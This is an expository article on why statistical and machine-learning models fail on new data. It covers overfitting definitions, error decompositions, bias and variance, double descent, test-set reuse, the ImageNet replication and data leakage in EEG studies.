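# Overfitting and the other reasons a model fails on new data

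## Fitting, generalising and the parts of a model's error

In statistics and machine learning, a model is a rule that turns inputs into predictions. A spam filter turns an email into a verdict, for example, and a credit model turns an applicant's income into a probability of default. Some models come from theory or expert judgement, but many come from a procedure that adjusts the rule until its predictions match a collection of past cases. Such a model generalises if it also predicts well on cases outside that collection. When it doesn't, people usually say it has overfitted, meaning that it matches accidents of the particular cases used to fit it. They are often right, but a model can also fail because it was too crude from the start, the world has changed, the new inputs are unlike anything in the old data, the old data didn't settle which pattern was right, somebody measured its earlier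 success badly, or nobody ever fitted it to data.

### Models, losses and distributions

The adjustable numbers in a model are its parameters. In the straight line y = a + bx, the parameters are a and b, and fitting the line means choosing values for them that bring its predictions close to the data. Statisticians measure closeness with a loss function, which gives a number for how bad one prediction is, given what actually happened. For yes-or-no tasks, the usual loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the average loss is the error rate. For numerical predictions, it is usually the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Shalizi (2016), in *Evaluating Statistical Models*, notes that one can sometimes measure the loss directly, in dollars or in harm to patients. How good a model looks can depend on which loss is used.

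A fitted model can be just a summary of its own data. Shalizi observes that an analyst who reports that the best-fitting slope in a data set was 4.02 can be wrong only by miscalculating. Using the slope to predict other cases requires assumptions.

People usually state those assumptions by imagining a process that produces cases with fixed probabilities, where each case is an input together with its outcome. The process behind the training data is the source distribution, P, and the process behind the cases on which people later use the model is the target distribution, Q. A model's error on P, also called its risk, is its average loss over everything P could produce, weighted by probability. Nobody can compute the risk because P is unknown, but anyone can compute the training error, which is the average loss on the cases used for fitting.

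Even full knowledge of P would not usually reduce the error to zero. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) give two reasons. Human labellers make mistakes, so some honest emails are labelled "spam", and classes can overlap. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule that guesses sex from height alone will be wrong for at least 40% of people of that height. The error that remains for the best possible rule is called the irreducible noise, or Bayes risk. It is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, and adding another input may reveal a pattern in part of what looked like noise. Shalizi points out that noise would exist even in a fully deterministic universe, because the variables in a model describe the world far more coarsely than physics would.

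### What independent draws guarantee

The standard theory assumes that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means that one draw carries no information about the next, and identical distribution means that every draw comes from the same P. The theory assumes little else, and P can have any shape. Under these assumptions, it gives a guarantee about averages, such as a model's error rate. If a model is fixed before seeing the data and then tested on n cases, the probability that its error rate on those cases differs from its error rate on P by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). This bound comes from an inequality that von Luxburg and Schölkopf credit to Chernoff and Hoeffding. For 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, the bound is about 0.0007.

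The condition "before seeing the data" is essential. A fitted model breaks it, because the procedure chose its parameters to suit the same data, and Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, likewise stresses that the standard results do not hold when a model is evaluated on its training data. Shalizi writes the training error as the error on P plus a luck term. For any one setting of the parameters this term averages to zero, but it differs between settings, so a procedure that looks for the smallest training error will favour settings with a favourable luck term as well as settings with a low error on P. von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe an extreme case. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 in the upper half and −1 in the lower. A rule that stores every training label and answers 1 for any other input has a training error of zero, but its error on P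 is one half, the same as guessing.

To get round this, practitioners commonly fit parameters on a training set, compare candidate models on a separate validation set, and keep a test set for one final estimate of the error on P. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The validation and test sets are separate because choosing a model is itself a mild form of fitting. Suppose a team compares 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 validation cases. The probability that at least one model's validation error is off by 2 percentage points or more can be a thousand times larger than for a single model. The upper bound on that probability therefore rises from 0.0007 to 0.67, which guarantees little, and the model that scores best is more likely than the others to have a validation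 error that is too low. With a margin of 3 points, the bound for all 1,000 models is only about 0.00003, so the harm from choosing among a fixed list is modest. The test set avoids the problem as long as nobody uses it to choose anything.

Researchers do not always distinguish between "validation set" and "test set". *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses the terms interchangeably for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because most researchers had both developed and tested their models on its validation set.

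The i.i.d. assumption gives no guarantee about Q unless Q equals P, and it doesn't guarantee a low error. A model that gets half of its training cases and half of all fresh cases wrong is useless, but it generalises perfectly in the technical sense because its two error rates match. The assumption may also be false for the data being used. von Luxburg and Schölkopf contrast handwritten digits from many different writers, where independence is a safe assumption, with drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive and chemists therefore hand-pick the few compounds to test. A random split of those compounds into training and test sets would not reveal the problem, because the same hand-picking shaped both sets, and it would appear only with compounds that no chemist had selected.

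Some researchers doubt that the distribution P exists. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, accept it as a useful idealisation for gambling devices and similarly stable settings, but not for most social ones. They imagine millions of credit records in which only three people share a certain very favourable profile, and two of the three happened to default. Few people would call two thirds the true probability of default for that profile, or refuse the next such applicant a loan. Höltgen and Williamson instead start from a finite population, of which the analyst sees a part, and count possible draws rather than using probabilities. They prove that if the sample is large enough and the model family has limited flexibility, the error on the drawn cases is close to the error on the rest in the great majority of draws.

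The objection is a sound warning against loose talk of "the" distribution. The arithmetic of error still holds, since each quantity can be an average over some named population instead, and the objection makes people name one. Höltgen and Williamson also borrow a formula from the statistician Meng that shows how much the way cases get into a sample can matter. The difference between the average error in a population of N cases and in a sample of l of them equals the correlation between being in the sample and being an error, times √((N − l)/l), times the standard deviation of the errors. With a population of one million, a sample of 10,000 and an error rate of 5%, a correlation of only 0.01 puts the sample's error rate about 2 points away from the population's. Under random sampling, the typical discrepancy would be about a tenth of that.

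### Three parts of the error on new cases

For any fitted model, whatever its kind,

error on Q = training error + (error on P − training error) + (error on Q − error on P).

The equation holds because everything on the right cancels except the error on Q. The difference between error on P and training error is the generalisation gap. Recht and colleagues call the difference between error on Q and error on P the "distribution gap".

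Suppose a model gets 2% of its training cases wrong, 5% of new cases from the same source, and 25% of the cases it is now used on. The 25% error is the sum of 2 points of training error, a 3-point generalisation gap and a 20-point distribution gap. An engineer who blames overfitting might simplify the model or collect more data from the original source, but eliminating all the overfitting would reduce the error by at most 3 points, to 22%.

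If training found the parameters with the smallest training error, replacing the fitted model with the best model of the same kind, the one with the lowest error on P, reduces the error on P by at most the generalisation gap, on average. The best model's training error cannot be lower than the fitted model's. Because the best model does not depend on the sample, its training error equals its error on P on average. Its error on P is therefore, on average, no lower than the fitted model's training error.

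The gain is often smaller. In another example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, the right answer is always 1, but noise flips one label in ten. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training case makes no mistakes on the training data and is wrong on about 18% of new cases, however large the sample. The generalisation gap is therefore about 18 points. The best possible rule, which always answers 1, is still wrong on 10% of new cases, so switching to it would reduce the error by only about 8 points.

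The parts have margins of error because the 5% and the 25% are estimates from samples, although the 2% is a plain count. If the 5% comes from 1,000 fresh cases, its 95% margin is about 1.4 points either way, so the generalisation gap could be anything from 1.6 to 4.4 points. Parts can also be negative, for example when the target contains easier cases than the source.

The identity divides the error into parts but does not by itself prove what caused them. A distribution gap of 20 points could come from a change in the mix of cases, a change in the relation between input and outcome, or careless labelling of the new cases. The parts can also affect one another. A simpler model, chosen to close the generalisation gap, may behave quite differently on the target and so raise or lower the distribution gap. The limit of 3 points assumes that the distribution gap stays at 20.

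Recht and colleagues faced this difficulty when they built a new test set for ImageNet. They followed the original recipe as closely as they could, yet the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. They wrote the drop as the sum of three terms. The first is an "adaptivity gap", which covers any inflation of the old score from years of tuning on the old test images. The second is the distribution gap, and the third is the sampling error of the new test set, which they call the "generalization gap", a narrower use of the term than the one here. They could bound the sampling error, since 10,000 images fix an accuracy to within about 1 point. But they saw no clear way to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for any single model, because they could no longer draw fresh images from the original process. To choose between the two explanations, they had to compare models of different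 ages.

A model's error can be correctly divided in more than one way. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applies the ImageNet study's breakdown to question-answering systems, while *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) divides the error on unfamiliar domains into four parts, beginning with underfitting of the training set. All these schemes calculate the parts by subtracting one error from the next in a series, so the parts depend on which errors the series includes.

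### Four parts of the error on the source

The 5 points of error on P can also be divided using the method in Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. It places three rules between zero error and the trained model: the best rule of any kind, the best rule in the chosen family (all straight lines, say, or all neural networks of a certain size), and the rule in that family with the smallest training error. Each part is the difference in error on P between one step and the next.

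| Part of the error on P | Where it comes from | What usually reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Even the best possible rule makes mistakes | More informative inputs, cleaner labels |
| Approximation error | The best model of the chosen kind is still wrong | A larger family of models |
| Estimation error | The sample was finite, so the best fit to it is not the best model in the family | More data, or a smaller family |
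| Optimisation error | The fitting procedure stopped short of the best fit | Longer or more exact fitting |

To use invented figures, the 5 points might consist of 1 of noise, 1 of approximation error, 2.5 of estimation error and 0.5 of optimisation error. A small simulation by Shalizi provides real figures. The outcome is 5 times the input plus noise with a variance of 1, the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the model is a line through the origin. The best-fitting slope from 20 cases was 4.78 instead of 5. Its mean squared error on P is 1 + (0.22)² × 1/3, or about 1.016, of which 1 is noise and 0.016 is estimation error. Approximation error is zero because the true relationship is a line through the origin, and optimisation error is zero because least squares finds the best-fitting slope exactly.

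Estimation error and the generalisation gap are easily confused because a small sample increases both. The generalisation gap is the difference between one model's performance on the training data and on new data. Estimation error is the difference in performance, on the same distribution, between the fitted model and the best model in its family, which is unknown in practice.

Enlarging the family of rules a model can choose from tends to reduce approximation error, because the larger family contains better rules, but it increases estimation error, because those rules are harder to find from a finite sample. Bottou and Bousquet added optimisation error to this older trade-off because computing time had also become a limit. When data are scarce and time is plentiful, one may as well minimise training error exactly, but when time is the limit, a looser fit can generalise better because it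 leaves time to process more examples. In their analysis of the time-limited case, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each example, gave the best generalisation although it was among the worst methods at minimising training error.

Papers define these parts differently, which matters when comparing them. Bottou and Bousquet define optimisation error as a difference in error on P. It can be negative, because a procedure that stops early may find a rule that does better on new cases than the exact best fit. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the theory for neural networks, measures optimisation error on the training data, where it cannot be negative. In place of estimation error, the review commonly uses the largest difference between training error and error on P for any rule in the family. Its parts therefore add up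 to an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself.

Many textbooks use the terms bias and variance instead. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf treat these as other names for approximation and estimation error, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) correctly notes that the pairs are only similar. Bias concerns the average of the models one would get from many different training samples, whereas approximation error concerns the best model in the family, and the average model need not match the best one.

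### A running example

A small artificial example illustrates most of these distinctions. The training inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always the square of the input. The loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. After fitting, the inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, but the outcome is still the square of the input.

P and Q thus share a relation between input and outcome and differ only in the inputs they produce. Their supports, the sets of inputs that each can produce, overlap only at the point 1. Neither has any noise, so anyone who knew the rule could predict every outcome exactly. The training outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the later ones between 1 and 4. The person fitting the model sees only the training cases and must choose a family of models, such as straight lines, without knowing that the outcome is the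 square of the input.

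## Overfitting: learning the accidents of a sample

The running example has no noise, but real data almost always do. Suppose each training outcome includes a small random error, and an analyst fits a polynomial with 20 coefficients to 20 cases. The curve can pass through every point, which makes its training error zero, but only by fitting the random errors, which will be different in the next sample. A quadratic would miss most of the training points but predict new cases much better. Almost all statisticians would call the 20-coefficient curve overfitted. They agree less about milder cases, because they use the word in at least four ways.

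### Four uses of the word

Many authors measure overfitting by the generalisation gap. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) cites Efron and Tibshirani, who defined the amount of overfitting this way in 1997. The definition gives a number without requiring any judgement about what the model has learned. However, nearly every fitted model has a positive gap, so nearly all fitting counts as overfitting unless somebody picks a threshold.

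The statistician Andrew Gelman defines overfitting by comparing two models, without using training error. Suzen (2017), in *Understanding overfitting*, quotes his definition: "a complicated model that gives worse predictions, on average, than a simpler model".

Other definitions describe what went wrong in the fit. According to IEEE's *Overfitting*, a reference page from the engineering association, an overfitted model has fitted sampling noise, measurement error and accidental structure as if they were signal. The page then treats overfitting and the generalisation gap as though they were the same thing.

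In conversation, people often use "overfitting" for any disappointing result on new data, whatever the reason. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call it an umbrella term for any unwanted drop in performance.

### How least squares absorbs noise

Least squares, which picks the parameters with the smallest squared training error, shows exactly how overfitting happens. Suppose we fit a model to n training cases, and it predicts with a weighted sum of k inputs, where the k weights are its parameters. Suppose also that some setting of the parameters gives the true relation, and that each outcome is the true value plus independent noise with variance s.

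The noise in the sample is a list of n random numbers. One can picture it as an arrow in n-dimensional space, with an expected squared length of ns. Adjusting k parameters moves the model's n predictions in k independent directions and no others. The noise favours no direction, so on average a share k/n of its squared length lies where the model can reach it, and least squares fits all of that share. What remains is (n − k)s, or, per case,

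expected training error = s(1 − k/n).

Now suppose the same n inputs occur again with fresh noise. The predictions still contain the old noise that the model absorbed, which adds ks to the total squared error. The fresh noise adds ns. Per case,

expected error on fresh outcomes = s(1 + k/n).

With 20 cases and a noise variance of 1, a model with 3 parameters has an expected training error of 0.85 and an expected error of 1.15 on fresh outcomes. With 10 parameters, the figures are 0.5 and 1.5. The true relation has an expected error of 1 on both, so the ten-parameter model has half its error on the training data but 50% more on fresh outcomes. Each extra parameter that captures nothing real lowers the expected training error by 0.05 and raises the expected error on fresh outcomes by the same amount.

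Shalizi's online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) derives a more general version, which holds for any fitting method under squared loss. The gap at the training inputs is twice the average covariance between the noise in a case and the model's prediction for that case. In other words, it measures how closely the predictions follow the noise. For least squares this comes to 2sk/n, the difference between the two formulas above. (The notebook's own last line drops the factor of 2.)

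Schmidt points out that training error alone cannot reveal overfitting. A training error of 0.5 could come from a model whose ten parameters have fitted half of a noise variance of 1, or from a model with three parameters and a noise variance of about 0.59. In least squares, an analyst who trusts the model can correct for this because the number of parameters is known. With ten parameters, dividing 0.5 by 1 − 10/20 recovers the noise variance of 1. Most modern methods have no such simple count, so the analyst needs fresh data.

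### A case that divides the definitions

Suppose ten inputs all matter, are uncorrelated in the sample, and each contribute 0.2 to the variance of the outcome. An analyst fits all ten to 20 cases with a noise variance of 1. The expected errors are again 0.5 and 1.5. By the gap definition this is severe overfitting, and the model has fitted half of the noise as if it were structure.

But leaving out one input would remove only 0.05 of the expected error on fresh outcomes and would add 0.2. The expected error is 1.65 for a model with nine of the inputs and 3 for a model with none. No smaller set of inputs predicts better, so the ten-input model has not overfitted by Gelman's definition.

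Even that verdict depends on what counts as simple. Multiplying all ten fitted coefficients by 0.8 would lower the expected error from 1.5 to 1.4. The model would still have ten coefficients, so it would be simpler only if the measure of simplicity takes their size into account. The philosophical abstract *What is overfitting?*, which separates the gap concept from the simplicity concept, remarks that the measure of simplicity is usually in the eye of the beholder.

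The definitions of overfitting divide differently when the data have no noise. Curth simulated outcomes from a curved function of five inputs, with 100 training cases, and predicted each new case from its nearest neighbours in the training set. Without noise, copying the single nearest neighbour gave zero training error but predicted new cases worse than averaging several neighbours did. The accident in this sample was where the training inputs happened to fall. The result counts as overfitting if the term means a gap between training error and error on new cases, or that a smoother, simpler rule predicts better, but not if it means mistaking noise for structure.

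Both examples are overfitting in the sense that the model matches the accidents of its sample and so loses accuracy on fresh data from the same source. The loss varies in size and can be worth accepting. Fitting noise adds 0.5 to the ten-input model's error, but every model with fewer inputs does worse.

### Statistical, adaptive and contextual overfitting

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped create the new ImageNet test set, distinguishes three kinds of overfitting by their cause. Statistical overfitting arises because a finite test set gives an unbiased but inexact estimate of a model's error. Adaptive overfitting arises when people consult the test set too often while choosing models, which then do worse on a fresh sample from the same source. Contextual overfitting arises when the new data differ in some way from the training data.

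Contextual overfitting is another name for the distribution gap, and the running example shows why that name can mislead. With unlimited noise-free cases between 0 and 1, least squares gives the line y = x − 1/6. Its mean squared error is about 0.006 on the training data and exactly the same on fresh cases from the source, because an unlimited sample has no accidents. Between 1 and 2, its error is 1.34. More cases from the source would not reduce that error, and the simplest model, which always predicts the training average of 1/3, does worse there, with an error of 4.76.

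In *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, Raginsky and Recht (2026) complain of "terminological drift" when people blame a poor result on out-of-distribution data or on overfitting to the training data. Such explanations mix facts that anyone can check, like the difference between two measured errors, with claims about a probability distribution that nobody can observe. They instead bound the error on one data set by the error on another plus a measure of how dissimilar the two sets are, without assuming anything about where either came from. On this approach, a fresh sample and a changed context differ only in how unlike the training data they are, which is some reason to use one name for failure in either case.

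In some cases there is a better reason to call the failure overfitting. Suppose a team trains a model on 100,000 patients from one hospital and wants to use it in many others. The team has a sample of only one hospital, and that hospital's habits are accidents of the sample in the ordinary sense. Data from more hospitals would help, just as more data help against ordinary overfitting, but another 100,000 patients from the same hospital would not. "Contextual overfitting" is a fair name when we can identify the population of contexts that the training context came from. If the world changed after training, or nobody can identify such a population, "distribution shift" is the better term because it doesn't suggest that a simpler model would help.

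### Bias and variance

Textbooks usually explain overfitting through a formula for the expected squared error. Imagine fitting the same kind of model to many different training samples and looking at its predictions for one input. The bias is the difference between their average and the true value, and the variance measures how much they scatter around that average. For any fitting method,

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

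In the ten-input example, the full model's expected squared error of 1.5 is the sum of 1 from noise, 0 from squared bias and 0.5 from variance. Leaving out one input raises the squared bias to 0.2 and lowers the variance to 0.45, for a total of 1.65. The textbook lesson is that a more complex model has less bias and more variance, so good prediction requires balancing the two.

Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, accepts the formula, which is always true for squared loss, but rejects the lesson drawn from it. One term need not be large when the other is small, and both can be zero. How they change depends on how one defines the models and their complexity.

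Curth's nearest-neighbour simulation supports him. With a noise variance of 25, both bias and variance fell as the rule was made simpler by raising the number of neighbours from 1 to about 10. The variance falls because averaging m outcomes reduces the noise variance to 25/m. The bias falls because the single nearest case usually lies to one side of the new input, whereas the average position of several neighbours tends to be closer to it. When Curth scored the same rules at the training inputs, the trade-off returned, because each case is its own nearest neighbour and copying it gives no bias.

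Recht is right that no law ties bias and variance together as a model grows. But a model has zero bias and zero variance only if it was already correct before anyone saw the data. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, a method that is linear in the outcomes, and whose predictions are unbiased whatever the true parameters are, cannot have an average variance below sk/n at the training inputs. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber's *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off*, published in The Annals of Statistics (2023), studies such limits more generally. They restrict what a method can achieve across many possible truths, but leave plenty of room to improve both terms on a particular problem by changing the method.

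### Perfect fits to noisy data

Curth quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". The k/n formulas seem to support this, since with as many parameters as cases, the expected training error is 0 and the expected error on fresh outcomes is 2s, twice that of the true model.

When a model has more parameters than there are training cases, many settings fit the training data perfectly, and the result depends on which one the fitting method picks. Suppose the outcomes of 20 cases are pure noise with a variance of 1, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the analyst picks the perfect fit whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. The last column of the table gives the expected error when both the inputs and the outcomes are new. It equals 1 + k/(n − k − 1) when k is below n − 1, and 1 + n/(k − n − 1) when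 k is above n + 1.

| Parameters (k) | Training error | Fresh outcomes, same inputs | Fresh outcomes, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.11 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 19 |
| 22 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| 40 | 0 | 2 | 2.05 |
| 200 | 0 | 2 | 1.11 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 2 | 1.01 |

With about 20 parameters, the model has barely enough freedom to fit every noisy outcome, and it often needs enormous coefficients to do so, which ruin its predictions everywhere else. With 2,000 parameters, it can fit the noise in many ways, and the fit with the smallest coefficients spreads the noise thinly over all of them. A new case's inputs line up with very little of that noise, so it barely affects the prediction. At the training inputs, the model still reproduces the noise in full, so the third column stays at 2. Curth shows that this holds for every model that fits the training data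 perfectly, however many parameters it has.

Belkin and colleagues coined the term double descent in 2019 for a pattern in which the error on new cases falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. The table lacks the first fall because its data are pure noise, with nothing to learn. *Deep Double Descent* (2019) later reported the pattern in neural networks trained for machine translation and for classifying images, some of them mislabelled. The pattern also appeared over the course of a single training run, and in some settings a larger training set increased the error on new cases. The formula behind the table can give the same result. With 40 parameters, going from 20 cases to 38 raises the expected error from 2.05 to 39, because it moves the model towards the peak.

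Examples of pure noise make large models look safer than they are, because choosing small coefficients also shrinks real patterns. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, analyse a problem with a real pattern, where the correct answer depends on one strong direction in the inputs and the rest of each input consists of many weak, irrelevant directions. When the strong direction has a variance of 100 and there are 50,000 weak ones with a variance of 1 each, a perfect fit to 500 training cases has a test error of about 0.25, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. With far fewer cases, a perfect fit is hardly better than always answering zero, and with far more, its test error approaches zero.

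Their labels have no noise, but the same geometry explains how a model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well. The pattern has to lie in a few strong directions, which the fit recovers well, while the noise is spread across many weak directions, where it has little effect on predictions. Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2020 that in linear regression a perfect fit is harmless in this way only if the number of unimportant directions is much larger than the sample size.

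Ranade and Sahai's main result is that the generalisation gap can be large and negative for a good model, and that reducing training error can make predictions worse even when the data contain no noise. Their deliberately artificial example has one strong direction with variance 100, 1,000 weak and irrelevant directions, and a single training case whose correct answer is 1. A model that fits this case exactly has a test error of 0.83. The best model one can build from the case predicts 10 for it, so its squared training error is 81, but its test error is only 0.09. The irrelevant directions make up most of the training case, so a model must overshoot the label to give the strong direction enough weight.

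Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify perfect fits to noisy data by what happens to the error on new cases as the training set grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches that of the best possible rule, tempered if it settles at some higher level, and catastrophic if the model ends up useless. The nearest-neighbour rule that was wrong on 18% of new cases, when 10% was the best possible, is an example of tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues put many real neural networks in the same category, which means that noise in their training labels does limited harm.

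Curth objects that "benign overfitting" contradicts itself, because overfitting ordinarily implies harm, and prefers "benign interpolation", where interpolation means fitting the training data perfectly. Ranade and Sahai similarly note that benign and tempered cases count as overfitting only because their gap is positive. *What is overfitting?* adds that a harmless perfect fit is puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to predict better. Under the gap definition, such a model has overfitted, which is consistent with its predicting well.

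### How much double descent explains

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, treat double descent as an edge case with little bearing on practice. It appears when researchers measure complexity by counting parameters, which may be a poor measure for neural networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar do not expect it when training includes suitable regularisation, meaning anything that holds the fit back, such as a penalty on large coefficients or stopping early. The table is consistent with this, since shrinking the coefficients of the 18-parameter model enough would remove the peak. Double descent is also generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size.

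They take much the same view of grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly and only much later starts to predict new cases well. Researchers have found it mostly on small algorithmic data sets. Jeffares and van der Schaar still value such oddities as tests of general theories, and credit double descent with prompting researchers to re-examine memorisation and the bias-variance trade-off.

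Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar had already shown in 2023 that the second descent disappears from several of Belkin's examples, leaving the familiar U-shaped curve, when the horizontal axis shows effective parameters, a measure of how much flexibility a model uses in its predictions for new inputs. Random forests, which average many decision trees, can use less flexibility on new inputs than on training inputs. When a forest fits its training data perfectly, it copies the label at each training input, much like a nearest-neighbour rule, but it averages over several cases elsewhere.

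The success of perfect fits is harder to dismiss than the peak. Bartlett, in *Modern machine learning methods*, a lecture abstract, observes that simple gradient methods predict extremely well in practice without any explicit effort to control complexity. His survey for the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians covers benign overfitting and implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to settle on some perfect fits rather than others. This tendency is well understood in least squares with more parameters than cases, where gradient descent that starts from zero and takes small enough steps arrives at the fit with the smallest coefficients, without any explicit penalty on their size. For deep networks, however, *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes it as still unclear whether any universal mechanism lets them fit noisy data harmlessly.

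Recht calls it terrible advice to tell students that a model which fits its training data perfectly won't generalise. He recommends finding as many such models as possible and choosing the one with the lowest error on a test set. Curth argues more cautiously that perfect fits may do no harm when the inputs are new and the method is smoother between training cases than at them, but that they still do harm when the same inputs recur. This can happen when a survey records age or income in broad bands, so that different people have identical inputs. Recht's approach also has no safeguard other than the test set, so it is only as reliable as that test set.

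## Overfitting to a test set, leaked data and faulty tests

A model can seem to stop generalising when only the measurement is at fault. If its first test score was too high, an accurate later score looks like a decline. If a later test marks correct answers wrong, the model looks worse than it is. Simplifying the model would not fix either problem.

### Choosing by the same test set

As with a validation set, the best of several scores on a test set tends to be too high, because the winning model probably owes part of its score to luck. In a small simulation, an analyst trained the same kind of model with 24 different settings on 400 cases of a yes-or-no task, tested each version on the same 100 cases, and reported the best score. Over 600 repetitions, that score exceeded the chosen model's accuracy on 10,000 new cases by 1.5 percentage points on average, and by 2 points or more 43% of the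 time.

With only 100 test cases, luck typically moves a score by about 3 points either way. If the 24 models had all been 91% accurate and their errors had been independent, the best score would have been about 5 points too high. The excess was probably smaller, because models with the same training data tend to get the same test cases wrong, and luck that affects every model equally doesn't change the gap between the best score and the rest.

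The problem can get much worse when people use the scores to build the next model, which Recht calls adaptive overfitting. Suppose the labels of 10,000 test cases are coin flips, and a team submits 1,000 rules that answer at random. The best rule will score about 51.6%. But if the team reverses every rule that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 on each case, the vote will score about 60% on the test set but only 50% on fresh cases. The bound for a fixed list of 1,000 models does not cover the vote, because the team used the test scores to build it.

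Roelofs and colleagues looked for overfitting to the test set in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores entrants see during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Entrants can tune their models only to the public part, and a random split means that both parts come from the same distribution. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between the public and private scores was under 2 points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger differences, and each had either a non-random split or very little independent test data. One had a public test set of 90 cases, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

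The results showed traces of adaptive overfitting. Differences too large to be chance were more common among the top tenth of submissions than among teams' first attempts, as one would expect if tuning caused them. But in the four most popular accuracy competitions, one of which drew 35,000 submissions, the effect among the top tenth was at most about 1 point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

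It is less clear why test sets stay reliable after so much reuse. Miller (2022) rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a popular question-answering benchmark, in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* and found no adaptive overfitting there either. Miller also proves that a test set can be reused more when the models make similar mistakes, which fits the simulation above. Another possibility is that researchers notice a new score only when it clearly beats the old record, so they learn little about the test set. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

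### Why scores fell on the rebuilt ImageNet

On the new ImageNet test set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones. They had come out of the most rounds of tuning on the old images, so they should have lost the most if tuning had inflated the old scores. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.1 extra points on the new ones. The figure was 1.7 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images for which Recht and colleagues also built a new test set. They acknowledge that this method would miss inflation that was the same for every model.

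Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were harder. To build both the old and the new sets, researchers had shown candidate photographs to paid annotators and asked which ones contained a given object. The share of annotators who pick an image is its selection frequency, and images with a high selection frequency are easier for models too. Recht and colleagues chose three sets of correctly labeled images from the same pool. When they matched the selection frequencies of the original set, average accuracy fell by 12 points. When they took images that at least 70% of annotators had picked, it fell by 3 points, and when they took the most frequently picked images, it rose by 2.

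Surprisingly, accuracy fell most on the set that was supposed to match the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of that drop to the matching itself. Only about ten annotators had seen each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The candidate images from the photo site Flickr included many unclear ones, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. When seven or eight annotators out of ten picked a Flickr image, its score was therefore more likely to be too high by chance than the same score for an ImageNet image.

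Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two piles have identical records, but the fair coins will still land heads half the time on later flips. In a simplified model of the image matching that uses Engstrom and colleagues' illustrative distributions, ten annotators per image produce a new set that is 71% like the original and 29% like the unfiltered pool.

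They then showed each image to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency had been 71% for the old set and 73% for the new one in the first measurement, but was 85% and 81% in the second. Better screening of annotators may explain why both figures rose. Correcting for the difference accounted for about 8 of the 11.7 points by which average accuracy had fallen, leaving 3.6 (±1.5). The original data also support this explanation, since repeating the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten raised the drop from 12 points to 14.

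So most of the fall came from a distribution gap that the testers had created by accident. The remaining 3.6 points could come from other differences between the images or from adaptive overfitting. The matching went wrong for the same reason that the best of 24 models looks better than it is. When people select on a noisy measurement, whatever they select tends to do worse when measured again.

### Leaked data

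Leakage means that a model gets information during training that it should not have, usually about the test cases. For example, published accuracies of 95% or more are common in research on diagnosing schizophrenia from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) reviewed 95 papers and concluded that models were evaluated wrongly in about 65% of the published work.

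The most common mistake is in how researchers split the data. One public data set contains recordings of 14 patients and 14 healthy people. Cutting each 12-minute recording into 10-second pieces gives about 2,000 cases, but from only 28 people. If a researcher assigns the pieces to training and test sets at random, almost every person ends up in both. A model can then learn to recognise individuals and memorise which of them were ill. When Racz and Csukly split this data set at random, a model based on decision trees was 97% accurate. When they kept all of each person's pieces in the same set, accuracy fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On two other data sets, accuracy fell by 13 and 30 percentage points.

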